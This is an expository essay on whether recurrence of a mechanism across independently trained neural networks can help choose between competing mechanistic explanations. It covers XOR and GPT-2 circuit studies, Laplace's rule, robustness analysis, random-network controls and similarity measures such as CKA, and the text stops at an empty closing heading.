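# Recurrence across independently trained networks as a criterion for mechanistic explanations

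## Why a single network can have several mechanistic explanations

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations take place inside a trained neural network. They can end up with several explanations of one network that all pass the usual tests, even though not all of them can be right. One proposed criterion for choosing between them is recurrence across independently trained networks, which means preferring the explanation that also holds in other networks. These other networks may have a different size or architecture, or may have been trained from a different seed (the random number that fixes a training run's initial weights and usually the order of its data).

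### What an explanation consists of

A mechanistic explanation consists of an algorithm that supposedly produces the network's behaviour and a mapping from the algorithm's steps to parts of the network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call these the "what" and the "where". In their example, an explanation of a vision network that recognises rectangles might assign edge detection to some modules, right-angle detection to others, and the check for four right angles to a final component.

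Given a sequence of unrelated words, A B C D, then some filler, then A B C again, a competent language model predicts D. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) study this copying task because it requires no knowledge of what the words mean. Most current language models are transformers, in which every position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds to. Attention heads move information from some positions to others. In the standard account, copying requires two kinds of head. At the position of D, the first kind records in the residual stream that the preceding word was C. At the end of the prompt, where the current word is again C, the second kind gives most of its attention weight to the position with that record and copies the word there, D, into the prediction.

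"The preceding word was C" is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents in a single neuron or in a direction of its activations (the numerical values its components take on a given input). The two heads and the connection between them form a circuit, a subgraph of the network's components and connections that carries out some behaviour. The algorithm is "find the earlier occurrence of the current word and repeat what came next". Assigning the algorithm's steps to particular heads completes the explanation.

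Researchers test such a claim by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to an average, and see how the model's answer changes. If copying fails without a certain head, the head matters, but this result alone does not show what the head contributes. An interchange intervention tests this more directly by replacing a component's internal value with the value it takes on another input. For example, researchers can run the model on a second prompt with E in place of D, save the output of the copying head, and insert it into the run on the first prompt. If that head carries the word to be copied, the model should now predict E.

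### Counting the explanations of a very small network

A bad explanation will often fail these tests. Méloux and colleagues asked whether only one good explanation passes them. They borrowed a term from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine its parameters uniquely. Mechanistic explanations are non-identifiable when two or more incompatible explanations pass the accepted tests. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but differ in the algorithm, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. A coarse account and a detailed account of the same network need not be incompatible.

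Competing explanations can be counted only if the network is small enough to search exhaustively. Méloux and colleagues used a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and trained it to compute XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logic gates in many ways, such as "A or B, and not both". An explanation of the network must identify the gates and the neurons that compute them. Interpretability researchers usually do these two steps in one of two orders, and Méloux and colleagues tried both.

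The first order starts with the circuit. They enumerated every subgraph that links the inputs to the output and ran each one as a separate network, with everything outside it deleted. A subgraph counted as a perfect circuit if it still gave the correct answer on all the validation data. They then interpreted each circuit's neurons layer by layer. A neuron could be interpreted as a gate if some division of its activation values separated the cases in which the gate returns 1 from those in which it returns 0. When several gates fitted, each started a separate branch of interpretations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543.

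The second order begins with the algorithm. One writes down a formula for XOR and searches for neurons that behave like its intermediate variables. The acceptance test is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of interchange interventions on which formula and network agree. For an intermediate variable $V$ and the neurons $N_V$ that the mapping assigns to it,

$$\mathrm{IIA}(V)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b,s}\mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{Alg}_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=\mathrm{Net}_{N_V\leftarrow N_V(s)}(b)\,\big]$$

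where $b$ (the base) and $s$ (the source) each run over all $n$ inputs, and the arrow means "overwrite with the value from the source". XOR has four inputs and so sixteen pairs. Take the formula "A or B, and not both", with the base (0,0) and the source (0,1). On the base, "A or B" is 0 and the formula returns 0. Overwrite that variable with its value on the source, which is 1, and the formula returns 1, because "not both" still holds. The network passes on this pair if its output also becomes 1 once the corresponding neurons take their values from the source. A perfect mapping passes on every pair for every variable.

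On this network, Méloux and colleagues tested only two of the 56 formulas their depth limit allowed. They found 159 perfect minimal mappings, where "minimal" means that nested versions of one mapping count once, and both formulas had some. So the test did not single out one algorithm or one location for it in the network.

These totals somewhat overstate the real disagreement between explanations. Méloux and colleagues list the results in detail for another XOR network, and some of the explanations are closely related. Two of the four formulas that fit that network amount to "at least one, and not both" and "not (both or neither)". These are the same condition by De Morgan's laws, and they occupy the same neurons with the labels 0 and 1 exchanged. In one circuit, two interpretations differ only over whether one neuron computes the OR of its two parents or copies the first parent. The two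 readings would give different outputs only if the first parent were off and the second on, which never happens because the first is off only when both inputs are 1 and the second is on only when both are 0. Other explanations on the list do conflict. For example, a single gate, "A or B", fits either of two first-layer neurons, and anyone editing the network would have to know which.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks with different seeds and two-input gates, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median rose from 38 to 910,000 when they began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the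 denser circuits. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. Training to a lower error reduced it only slightly. Even random networks that happened to compute a gate before any training had several explanations, which suggests that much of the multiplicity comes from how permissive the tests are.

### Living with several explanations, or adding a criterion

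One response is that having several explanations is not a problem. On this pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, and two explanations can both do that. Méloux and colleagues point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also recall a dispute over a method that looks for directions in a network's activations that correspond to an algorithm's variables. Critics objected that the method's interventions could work through pathways that are normally dormant, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Part of the defence was that the resulting explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. That is a fair answer if the goal is prediction and control, but not if the goal is to learn what the network actually does.

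The obvious criterion for choosing a single explanation is sparsity, which means preferring the circuit with the fewest components. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, sparsity did not single out one explanation, partly because it ranks circuits but not their interpretations. In the second XOR network, one of the twelve sparsest circuits still had 24 interpretations. Méloux and colleagues also doubt the principle, since one extra node is a poor reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. They are more favourable to a stricter use of causal abstraction, the theory behind interchange interventions. This would require an explanation to account for all the network's internal states and to justify causally whatever it leaves out. They also suggest, drawing on cognitive neuroscience, that an explanation should be trusted only after it has passed many tests of different kinds.

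### Does the problem reach language models?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a dozen neurons computing a logic gate are far simpler than a language model, but they leave the burden of proof with anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale. They also studied a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which are tiny. They could not search the earlier layers, so the figure applies to the whole network only if those layers also contain a valid circuit.

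Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, but several groups looked for counterexamples in 2026. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, worked mainly with GPT-2, an early and much-studied model. They studied indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, shared 96 of them, and both chose the right name every time. Across twenty such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Without the penalty, only 20 did, so the penalty did not cause the low overlap.

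However, the acceptance test in that experiment was lenient, because a circuit passed on a sentence if it ranked the right name above the one wrong name. Chen and colleagues also ran a different search method under two objectives. The lowest overlap between circuits from different runs was about 6% when the method only had to get the task right, and 34% when it had to match the full model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. The stricter objective made the circuits more similar, but some still differed in a large share of their connections.

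Circuits with different connections can implement the same algorithm. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for the copying task from five models of the Pythia family, varying only how common the copied words were in the training data. In the largest model, even two extractions with words from the same frequency range shared only 39% of their connections on average. Yet the connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. In all but the smallest model, a core common to most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance, and interchange interventions between rare and common words succeeded. To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, they also trained small transformers to follow two distinct rules, and the tests told the mechanisms apart. The copying circuits therefore appear to perform the same computation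 through different connections. Whether a network has one explanation or several depends here on the level of description, meaning how much detail an explanation specifies, from individual weights up to an abstract algorithm.

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the method of analysis, applying combinations of search objectives, kinds of ablation, scoring metrics and other settings from published work to GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 returned a circuit. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections, and their functional agreement was barely above chance. About 48% of the circuits located the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% in late ones. Differences in circuit size explain some of this disagreement, but 27% of pairs of equal size still differed on whether the behaviour was in early, middle or late layers,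 compared with 38% for random subgraphs. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and changed the inputs, on another task and in other models. But Mahale's circuits cannot all be routes through one computation, at least by the measure of function used there. Some may be poor circuits that a defensible setting failed to exclude.

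*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), a pilot study of three small language models, found the same kind of redundancy among single neurons. It used at most eleven two-step questions per model, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group. Replacing a group's values with those from the first-step question (who the main character is) usually changed the model's answer to the first-step answer, in this case from Scar to Simba. Where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it alone for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. This happened mostly where the model had been unsure of its answer.

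### Recurrence as a further criterion

All the criteria so far test an explanation only in the network it describes. Recurrence means that researchers find the same feature, circuit or algorithm in several independently trained networks. If two explanations of an XOR network passed every test, researchers using recurrence as a criterion would train fifty more networks from other seeds, apply the same tests to each, and prefer the explanation that kept passing.

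The idea rests on the universality hypothesis, the claim that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), a study of small networks trained on group arithmetic, distinguishes strong and weak forms of this hypothesis. In the strong form, the same specific features and circuits arise in every network. In the weak form, a common principle or family of features and circuits recurs, but which members of it each network learns is somewhat arbitrary. For the copying task, the strong form would require every model to develop the same features and the same circuit. The weak form would require only that every model match the current word to its earlier occurrence and copy what followed, even if the features and connections differed between models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the terms differently in their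 survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, reserving the strong form for convergence of internal representations and the weak form for convergence of algorithms.

Changing the seed can change the size of a circuit. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with the GPT-2 small architecture that differed only in seed. All five were about 99% accurate on indirect object identification. The researchers looked for the smallest set of attention heads whose values, when copied from another prompt, made the model give that prompt's answer. Exactly one pair of heads sufficed in each model. When they raised the required success rate to 95%, some models still needed two heads and others needed three.

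## How recurrence could count as evidence about one network

Anyone who uses recurrence to choose between two explanations of a network is drawing a conclusion about that network from facts about others. Suppose that explanations A and B of one network both pass every test, and that researchers then train fifty more networks from other seeds. The argument for preferring A runs as follows:

1. Researchers can tell which of the two mechanisms each of the fifty networks uses.
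2. Most of the fifty use A.
3. The original network is comparable to the fifty, in the sense that nothing known about it beforehand makes A less likely there than elsewhere.
4. The tests on the original network do not favour B strongly enough to outweigh the other networks.

If all this holds, the original network probably uses A. It may still be one of the exceptions.

### Claims about one network and claims about many

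*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) borrows a useful distinction from psychology between idiographic and nomothetic research. Idiographic research describes an individual case, such as the circuit that one network uses. Nomothetic research looks for general claims, such as which circuit networks of a given kind use, and treats individual networks as a sample from a population. Trott calls each network in the sample a model instance and defines it by its architecture, initial parameters and training data.

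In a companion blog post, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of a small Pythia model link adjectives to their nouns. This may be a complete idiographic result, but it cannot be a nomothetic one as it stands, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect the same function in the same two heads of a network trained from another seed. Only something more abstract could carry over to other networks, such as what the heads do or when in training they appear. Trott thinks a shared function is probably the only strict requirement for calling two circuits the same, but that further similarities add confidence.

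The recurrence criterion uses a general (nomothetic) finding to answer a question about one network (an idiographic question). Trott considers the objection that interpretability is idiographic, so nobody needs to generalise. He grants that this would remove the problem, but replies that the field does seem to be looking for universal circuits, and that its work would be much more tractable if they existed. He quotes a 2020 essay by Olah and colleagues on this point. If the same visual features recurred everywhere, researchers could catalogue them in something like a periodic table. If they mostly did not, researchers would have to study a few models of particular importance to society and hope that these stopped changing every year. Trott's reply explains why people want general claims, but does not show that a general claim settles anything about a particular network.

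Another objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits of any new network, so nobody will need to guess at them from other networks. Trott answers that researchers would still need a vocabulary for the similarities and differences between networks, and that a theory of which networks share mechanisms would itself be a sign of progress. Non-identifiability suggests a second answer, which is that producing candidate explanations faster does not help anyone decide which to believe. Automated search can easily produce many of them, as Mahale's thousands of circuits for one behaviour of one model illustrate.

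### Recurrence as a prior probability

How much should the other networks count? Suppose for simplicity that every network uses either A or B, and let $\theta$ be the share of comparable networks that use A. Someone who has not yet examined any network might regard every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally credible. If this person then finds A in $k$ of $n$ networks, the probability that the next network uses A is the average value of $\theta$, with each value weighted by how well it fits the count:

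$$P(A\mid k,n)=\frac{\int_0^1\theta\cdot\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{k}(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta}=\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. It gives 1/2 when there are no observations and comes close to the observed share $k/n$ when there are many.

In an invented example, 48 of the 50 networks use A. The rule then gives 49/52, or about 0.94, as the probability that the original network uses A. This is a prior probability, which means that it takes no account of tests on the original network itself. Let $E$ stand for the results of those tests. By Bayes' theorem,

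$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{k+1}{n-k+1}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

The prior odds are 49 to 3, or about 16 to 1 in favour of A. Suppose that interventions on the original network give results that are 20 times as probable under B as under A. The odds become 49 to 60, and the probability of A falls to about 0.45. One fairly strong test of the network itself has then outweighed the evidence from fifty other networks. If the direct tests fit A and B equally well, however, the odds stay at about 16 to 1. People propose the recurrence criterion for this case, in which only the prior favours one explanation over the other.

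Small samples limit how much evidence recurrence can provide. If A appears in all $n$ networks, the rule gives odds of only $n+1$ to 1. For the five GPT-2-style models that He, Wu and colleagues compared, the odds could therefore be at most 6 to 1.

The starting assumption about $\theta$ matters too. According to the strong form of the universality hypothesis, every comparable network learns the same circuit, so $\theta$ can only be 0 or 1. Anyone sure of this would need to examine only one more network. The weak form predicts a family of related mechanisms, so there are more than two possibilities to consider. If $m$ mechanisms are equally credible at the start, the rule becomes $(k+1)/(n+m)$, which gives 0.88 for 48 networks out of 50 when $m$ is 6.

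### Which networks belong in the sample

The rule applies to the original network only if that network is exchangeable with the others. Networks are exchangeable when the probability of any pattern of As and Bs among them depends only on how many there are of each, not on which network has which. In practice, this means nobody knows anything in advance that sets the original network apart. A fifty-first run of the same training script with a random seed would qualify, but a network chosen because it behaved strangely would not, since whatever made it behave strangely may also have given it an unusual mechanism.

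Exchangeable networks can be very similar, which limits how far the conclusion extends. Fifty runs that share their data, architecture and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) are a good basis for predicting another run with the same settings, but a poor one for predicting a network trained on other data with another optimiser. The second prediction requires counting training recipes, and the researchers have tried only one. If all fifty runs used A, the rule would give a probability of 0.98 that another seed of the same recipe would too. But if seeds of one recipe always agree, the fifty runs amount to a single observation about recipes, and the rule with $k=n=1$ gives 2/3 for a new recipe. The count also misleads if the runs are near-copies, for instance because they all continue from the same partly trained weights.

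The original network's reference class is the set of networks from which one generalizes to it, and the estimate can depend heavily on which networks are included. Suppose that four of the fifty networks in the example are as wide as the original, and that both exceptions are among these four. The whole sample still gives 0.94, but the four wide networks alone give (2+1)/(4+2), or 0.5. The wide networks resemble the original more closely, but there are very few of them. To choose between the classes, one has to know which properties of a network affect its mechanism, because probability theory does not settle the choice.

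Trott collected some evidence of this kind on attention heads that attend to the preceding token, as the first of the two heads in the copying circuit does. He followed such heads through training in nine seeds each of four Pythia sizes. The curves of this attention's strength over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The layer in which the heads formed varied much more, even between seeds. So a reference class that works for predicting when a head forms may not work for predicting its layer. Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not test what they contribute to the model's predictions. One objection is that such simple heads and such similar networks make an easy case. Trott replies that he chose them for that reason, since generalisation should be possible here if it is possible at all.

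Developers rarely release several seeds of a model, which makes recurrence hard to study. Trott thinks there is a more basic problem, because existing models reflect research and commercial interests and are not a representative sample of possible models. He replies that a question can be important and still be hard to investigate, and suggests starting with Pythia and OLMo 2, two open model families. Researchers can therefore measure recurrence most easily in small networks that are cheap to retrain, but the networks people most want to understand usually come from a single, very expensive training run.

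### When both explanations fit every network

The calculation assumed that researchers know which mechanism each of the fifty networks uses. But they turned to other networks because their tests could not determine which mechanism the original one uses, and the same tests may fail on the others in the same way.

Let $S_i$ be the set of explanations that pass every test on network $i$. Keeping only the explanations that hold in all the networks leaves the intersection $S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_n$. If the first three sets are {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, B, C, E}, this eliminates C, D and E but does not separate A from B. If A and B also belong to every later set, testing more networks will not separate them. In terms of Bayes' theorem, each network's results are equally probable under A and B, so the combined likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many networks are tested.

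Most of these sets will have several members if other networks resemble the small logic-gate networks of Méloux and colleagues, hardly any of which had only one valid explanation. How much the sets overlap depends on why the extra explanations fit. Some may fit only because of one network's particular weights. These will vary with the seed, so intersecting the sets will quickly remove them. Others, such as the two XOR formulas that are equivalent by De Morgan's laws, follow from the logic of the task and will recur together with the right explanation.

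The intersection can also select an algorithm but not its location, because neuron 2 of one network has no natural counterpart in a network trained from another seed. If an OR gate fits either of two neurons in the original network, researchers can't use other networks to choose between the two unless they can first match neurons across networks.

The best reply is that researchers can choose which networks to train next. Suppose B requires the network to store three intermediate values at once and A requires only two. Researchers could then train networks too narrow to store three. If those networks still performed the task, B could not be their mechanism. But a network different enough from the original to distinguish A from B may be too different to belong to its reference class, since a wide network could use B even if a narrow one cannot. Sometimes no experiment can distinguish the two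 explanations in any network that anyone can build, and they may then be two descriptions of the same mechanism.

### Robustness analysis

Biologists were arguing about a similar inference decades before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) noted that every workable model of an ecosystem contains false simplifications, so a result may come from the simplifications rather than the biology. He proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and he called a result a robust theorem if the models agreed on it.

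One of his robust theorems is that species in an uncertain environment evolve to live in a broader range of conditions. He derived it from a geometrical model, an optimisation argument and a simple genetic model. His example of a non-robust theorem was that populations with a high intrinsic rate of growth have a smaller average size. Some standard equations imply this, but adding a term for predation can reverse the result even in the simplest of them. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, placed the strategy in a much older tradition of using several means of detection to "triangulate" on one phenomenon.

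Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, objected that agreement between models is not evidence. If we know that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. If we know that they are all false, or don't know whether any of them is true, their agreement proves nothing. Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, points out that this objection is damaging because modellers look for agreement precisely when all their models are idealised and therefore, strictly speaking, false.

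The reply came in the same year. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, argued that a useful model is partly true and partly false, and that the aim is to find out what follows from the true part. Let $C$ be the core that all the models share, $V_1,\dots,V_m$ the parts that vary between them, and $R$ the result. If every combination of the core with a variable part implies the result, then

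$$C\wedge(V_1\vee V_2\vee\dots\vee V_m)\Rightarrow R$$

If the variable parts cover all the admissible alternatives, one of them must hold, so $C$ alone implies $R$. If they cover only some, a wider range justifies more confidence in that implication. Determining whether $C$ is true still requires observation.

Weisberg accepts that robustness alone confirms nothing about the world. In his account, it yields a conditional claim that, other things being equal, the result will follow wherever the common structure exists. His example is a pesticide that kills both predators and prey, which raises the number of prey relative to predators in the simplest model of the two populations. This remains so after modellers add limits to prey growth and to how much each predator can eat, although such changes destroy other features of the model. He insists that the models be sufficiently diverse, since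 otherwise the result may depend on the choice of models. Harris writes in *Epistemic value of independent lies* that the dispute over whether any of this amounts to confirmation is still unresolved.

The objection has less force against recurrence across networks. Trained networks are things that researchers observe, not idealised models of something else, so each training run adds data. In Levins's terms, the core is whatever the runs share, such as the task and the architecture. The seed is the part that varies, and the result is that researchers find mechanism A. But what researchers find also depends on their method. If they use the same method on every network, it belongs to the core, and agreement between fifty seeds shows only that this kind of training and this method together lead researchers to find A. They might find A because of the method alone.

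### Networks with random weights as a control

A direct way to check is to apply the method to networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, small auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The dictionary often has tens of thousands of features, so researchers usually use a language model to interpret them. The language model is given passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation. It is then given passages with some words marked and uses the explanation to judge whether the marked words activate the feature. The more accurate these judgements are, the more interpretable the feature counts as.

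Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They did the same with untrained counterparts of each model. One was the model before its first training step. For the others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either everywhere or everywhere except in the token embeddings. To check that the scores could be low, they also ran the trained model on meaningless input, in which each token received a new random vector every time it occurred.

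In the largest model, features from the trained and random networks were about equally interpretable by this measure, and only the meaningless input brought the scores down to near chance. In the smallest model, the random networks scored lower than the trained one. The features also differed in a way the scores did not capture. Those in the random networks tended to respond to a single token or a handful of tokens, while those in the trained networks responded to a greater variety of tokens in deeper layers, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties.

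Heap and colleagues suggest that the interpretable features found in a random network come from its input. Any particular word is rare in a text, and random weights may largely preserve this sparse structure or even sharpen it. They found some support for both possibilities in toy data. The features a sparse autoencoder finds may therefore really be present in the random network, even though the network did not learn them. Other kinds of data may give different results. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess-playing transformers in which sparse autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

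A feature that responds to one particular word could appear in fifty trained networks and also in fifty random ones. Its recurrence would then not be evidence that training produced it, let alone that the networks use it. Heap and colleagues compared average scores and did not match individual features between networks, so their experiment does not show how often this happens. They also stress that sparse autoencoders may well capture something in trained networks that random ones lack.

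Researchers can guard against the problem by running the same analysis on random networks and counting only findings that do not also appear in them. A finding supports A only to the extent that it is more probable when A is present than when A is absent, and random networks help to estimate how often the method reports A in networks that have learned nothing. This control is harder to apply to circuits, because a language model with random weights cannot perform the task the circuit is supposed to explain. Researchers studying circuits can instead vary the method, since two methods with different weaknesses are less likely to produce the same false result.

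### Different circuits with the same output

Networks that behave alike may also work differently. A well-known demonstration from neuroscience concerns the pyloric rhythm, a repeating three-phase pattern of nerve activity that drives muscles in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal must tune its neurons and synapses to produce this rhythm. They simulated a circuit with a pacemaker, two follower neurons and seven inhibitory synapses. The pacemaker silences both followers, which then fire on the rebound, one a little before the other.

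Prinz and colleagues used five versions of the pacemaker, five of the earlier follower and six of the later one, which makes 150 combinations. Each synapse had five or six possible strengths, from absent to strong enough to control the receiving neuron completely. They simulated all 20,250,000 circuits that these neurons and strengths could form. In 4,047,375 of them (20%), the neurons fired in the right order. They then required 15 measures of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst, to lie within two standard deviations of the average in recordings from 99 lobsters. This stricter test was passed by 452,516 circuits (2.2% of all those simulated). These included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses ranged over every strength from zero to the maximum.

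Researchers can therefore infer very little from a normal rhythm about the strength of most synapses in the circuit. Similarly, if fifty networks perform a task equally well, that is no evidence that they share a mechanism. Researchers have to look for the mechanism in each network separately, as the first premise of the argument requires. They may then find that an explanation of one network is rare among the others, in which case its low recurrence would count against it even though it is correct for that network.

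The counts do not show how common such cases are. Prinz and colleagues sampled a grid of possible circuits evenly, so they learned how many circuits would work, not how often a growing animal would arrive at each. Training could likewise favour a few of the many mechanisms that would work, and those few would recur. Circuits that emerge from a search are a closer analogy to trained networks. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes evolved model circuits that all produce the pyloric rhythm with similar timing, yet seven of their 15 parameters spanned more than 94% of the allowed range. Real animals may not vary as much. In *Models wagging the dog*, Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues used their own experiments and models to critically examine the conclusion that they do.

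Tougher requirements might reduce the variety. Prinz and colleagues note that real circuits have to keep working while chemical signals alter their neurons' properties, and that fewer of the simulated circuits might pass if they had to do the same. Méloux and colleagues similarly found fewer explanations for one network when they trained it on several logic gates.

Some features did recur in the simulations. The synapse from the earlier follower to the later one could have a strength of up to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), but it exceeded 3 in only 0.1% of the circuits that passed the strict test. It is weak in real animals too. The successful circuits also share a general plan, in which a pacemaker inhibits two followers that recover at different speeds, though this is partly because Prinz and colleagues built them that way. The circuits appear to share one mechanism if we compare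 their general plans, but to have almost nothing in common if we compare their synaptic strengths. The number $k$ in Laplace's rule therefore also depends on which level of description we choose.

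## Deciding whether two networks use the same mechanism

To count the networks that use mechanism A, researchers need a rule for when two networks have the same mechanism. Identical behaviour is not enough, as the simulated lobster circuits showed. Requiring identical weights would be too strict, because networks that are plainly the same can have very different weights.

### Symmetries of a network

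A network with one hidden layer computes $f(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where the activation function $\sigma$ acts on each hidden neuron separately. Row $i$ of $W_1$ holds the incoming weights of neuron $i$, and column $i$ of $W_2$ holds its outgoing weights. Swapping two rows of $W_1$ and the same two columns of $W_2$ reorders the neurons without changing any output. A layer of 1,024 neurons has 1,024! orderings that all compute the same function, though any two may look unrelated if we compare their weights entry by entry. A change of weights that does not change the function is called a symmetry of the network.

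ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero, adds another symmetry, because we can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number $\alpha$ and its outgoing weights by $1/\alpha$ without changing the network's outputs. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, also use less obvious symmetries. A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero can have any incoming weights. We can also duplicate a neuron and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. And if a direction of the input never varies in the data, such as a pixel that is always black, the weights applied to it can take any value without affecting the outputs on that data.

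Transformers can have a further symmetry in the residual stream. Let $x$ be the vector in the stream and $R$ a rotation (strictly, an orthogonal matrix, which may include a reflection). If we multiply every matrix that writes to the stream by $R$, the stream carries $Rx$. If we also replace every matrix $W$ that reads from it with $WR^T$, each reading component still receives $WR^TRx=Wx$. This works only if the normalisation before each layer is compatible with the rotation. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size, which a rotation preserves, but then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which breaks the symmetry. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) restores it by first absorbing the gains into the next weight matrix.

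ReLU neurons can't be rotated freely the way the residual stream can, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would mix them. So it makes sense to look for a particular neuron's counterpart in another network, but a particular coordinate of the residual stream may not have one.

### Comparing activations

Instead of comparing weights, researchers can run both networks on the same inputs and compare their activations. They can correlate every neuron of one network with every neuron of the other, then either pair each neuron with its best match or look for the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. The result does not depend on the order of the neurons or on positive rescaling of their activations. Researchers can compare attention heads in much the same way, using their attention patterns.

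A high correlation means only that two neurons respond to the same inputs in the test set. A neuron that responds to snow and one that responds to skis will correlate strongly if the photographs with snow are mostly of ski slopes. The best match among several thousand candidates will also correlate to some extent by chance, so its score should be compared with a baseline. And later layers may use two similar neurons for different purposes.

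A low correlation can also mislead. Suppose one network has two uncorrelated neurons $a$ and $b$ with equal variance, and another has $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The second pair is a rotation of the first and carries the same information, but no neuron in one network has a correlation above 0.71 with any neuron in the other. After a random rotation of 512 such neurons, a typical correlation would be about 0.04 in magnitude.

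Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith et al. (2019) proposed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoids matching neurons. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of the two networks, with one row for each input and one column for each neuron, after subtracting the mean of each column. The linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert X^TY\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^TX\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^TY\rVert_F}$$

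where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator equals the inner product of $XX^T$ and $YY^T$. These are two tables of how similar each pair of inputs looks within each network, so CKA compares patterns of similarity. As *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, it is the cosine of the angle between the two tables. It runs from 0 to 1 and does not change if we rotate either set of activations or multiply the whole set by one number. In the example with $a$ and $b$, it is exactly 1.

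Canonical correlation analysis, an older method, finds the linear combinations of neurons in the two networks that correlate best. Its result stays the same under any invertible linear transformation of either network's activations, including ones that stretch some directions more than others. Kornblith et al. showed that no measure with this property can meaningfully compare representations that have more dimensions than there are data points, because with so few points some linear transformation will usually turn any set of activations into any other. They also found that CKA, unlike canonical correlation analysis, reliably identified corresponding representations in networks trained from different initialisations.

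But CKA is sensitive to some changes that don't affect a network's function. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated ReLU neurons with equal variance, multiplying one neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged. Each neuron still has a correlation of 1 with its old version, but the CKA between the original layer and the rescaled one is $199/(10\sqrt{10{,}099})$, or about 0.20, rather than 1. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity* (2022) proves that simple function-preserving transformations can greatly lower the CKA between two copies of one representation. It also gives an optimisation procedure that makes the score high or low with little effect on the networks' behaviour.

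*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) cites two benchmark studies in which measures of this kind could miss changes that badly hurt a network's performance and respond too strongly to harmless ones. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), CKA grouped the networks by architecture on each of three tasks, which could reflect different algorithms or only different geometry in networks that all use the same algorithm.

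### Are language models rotated copies of each other?

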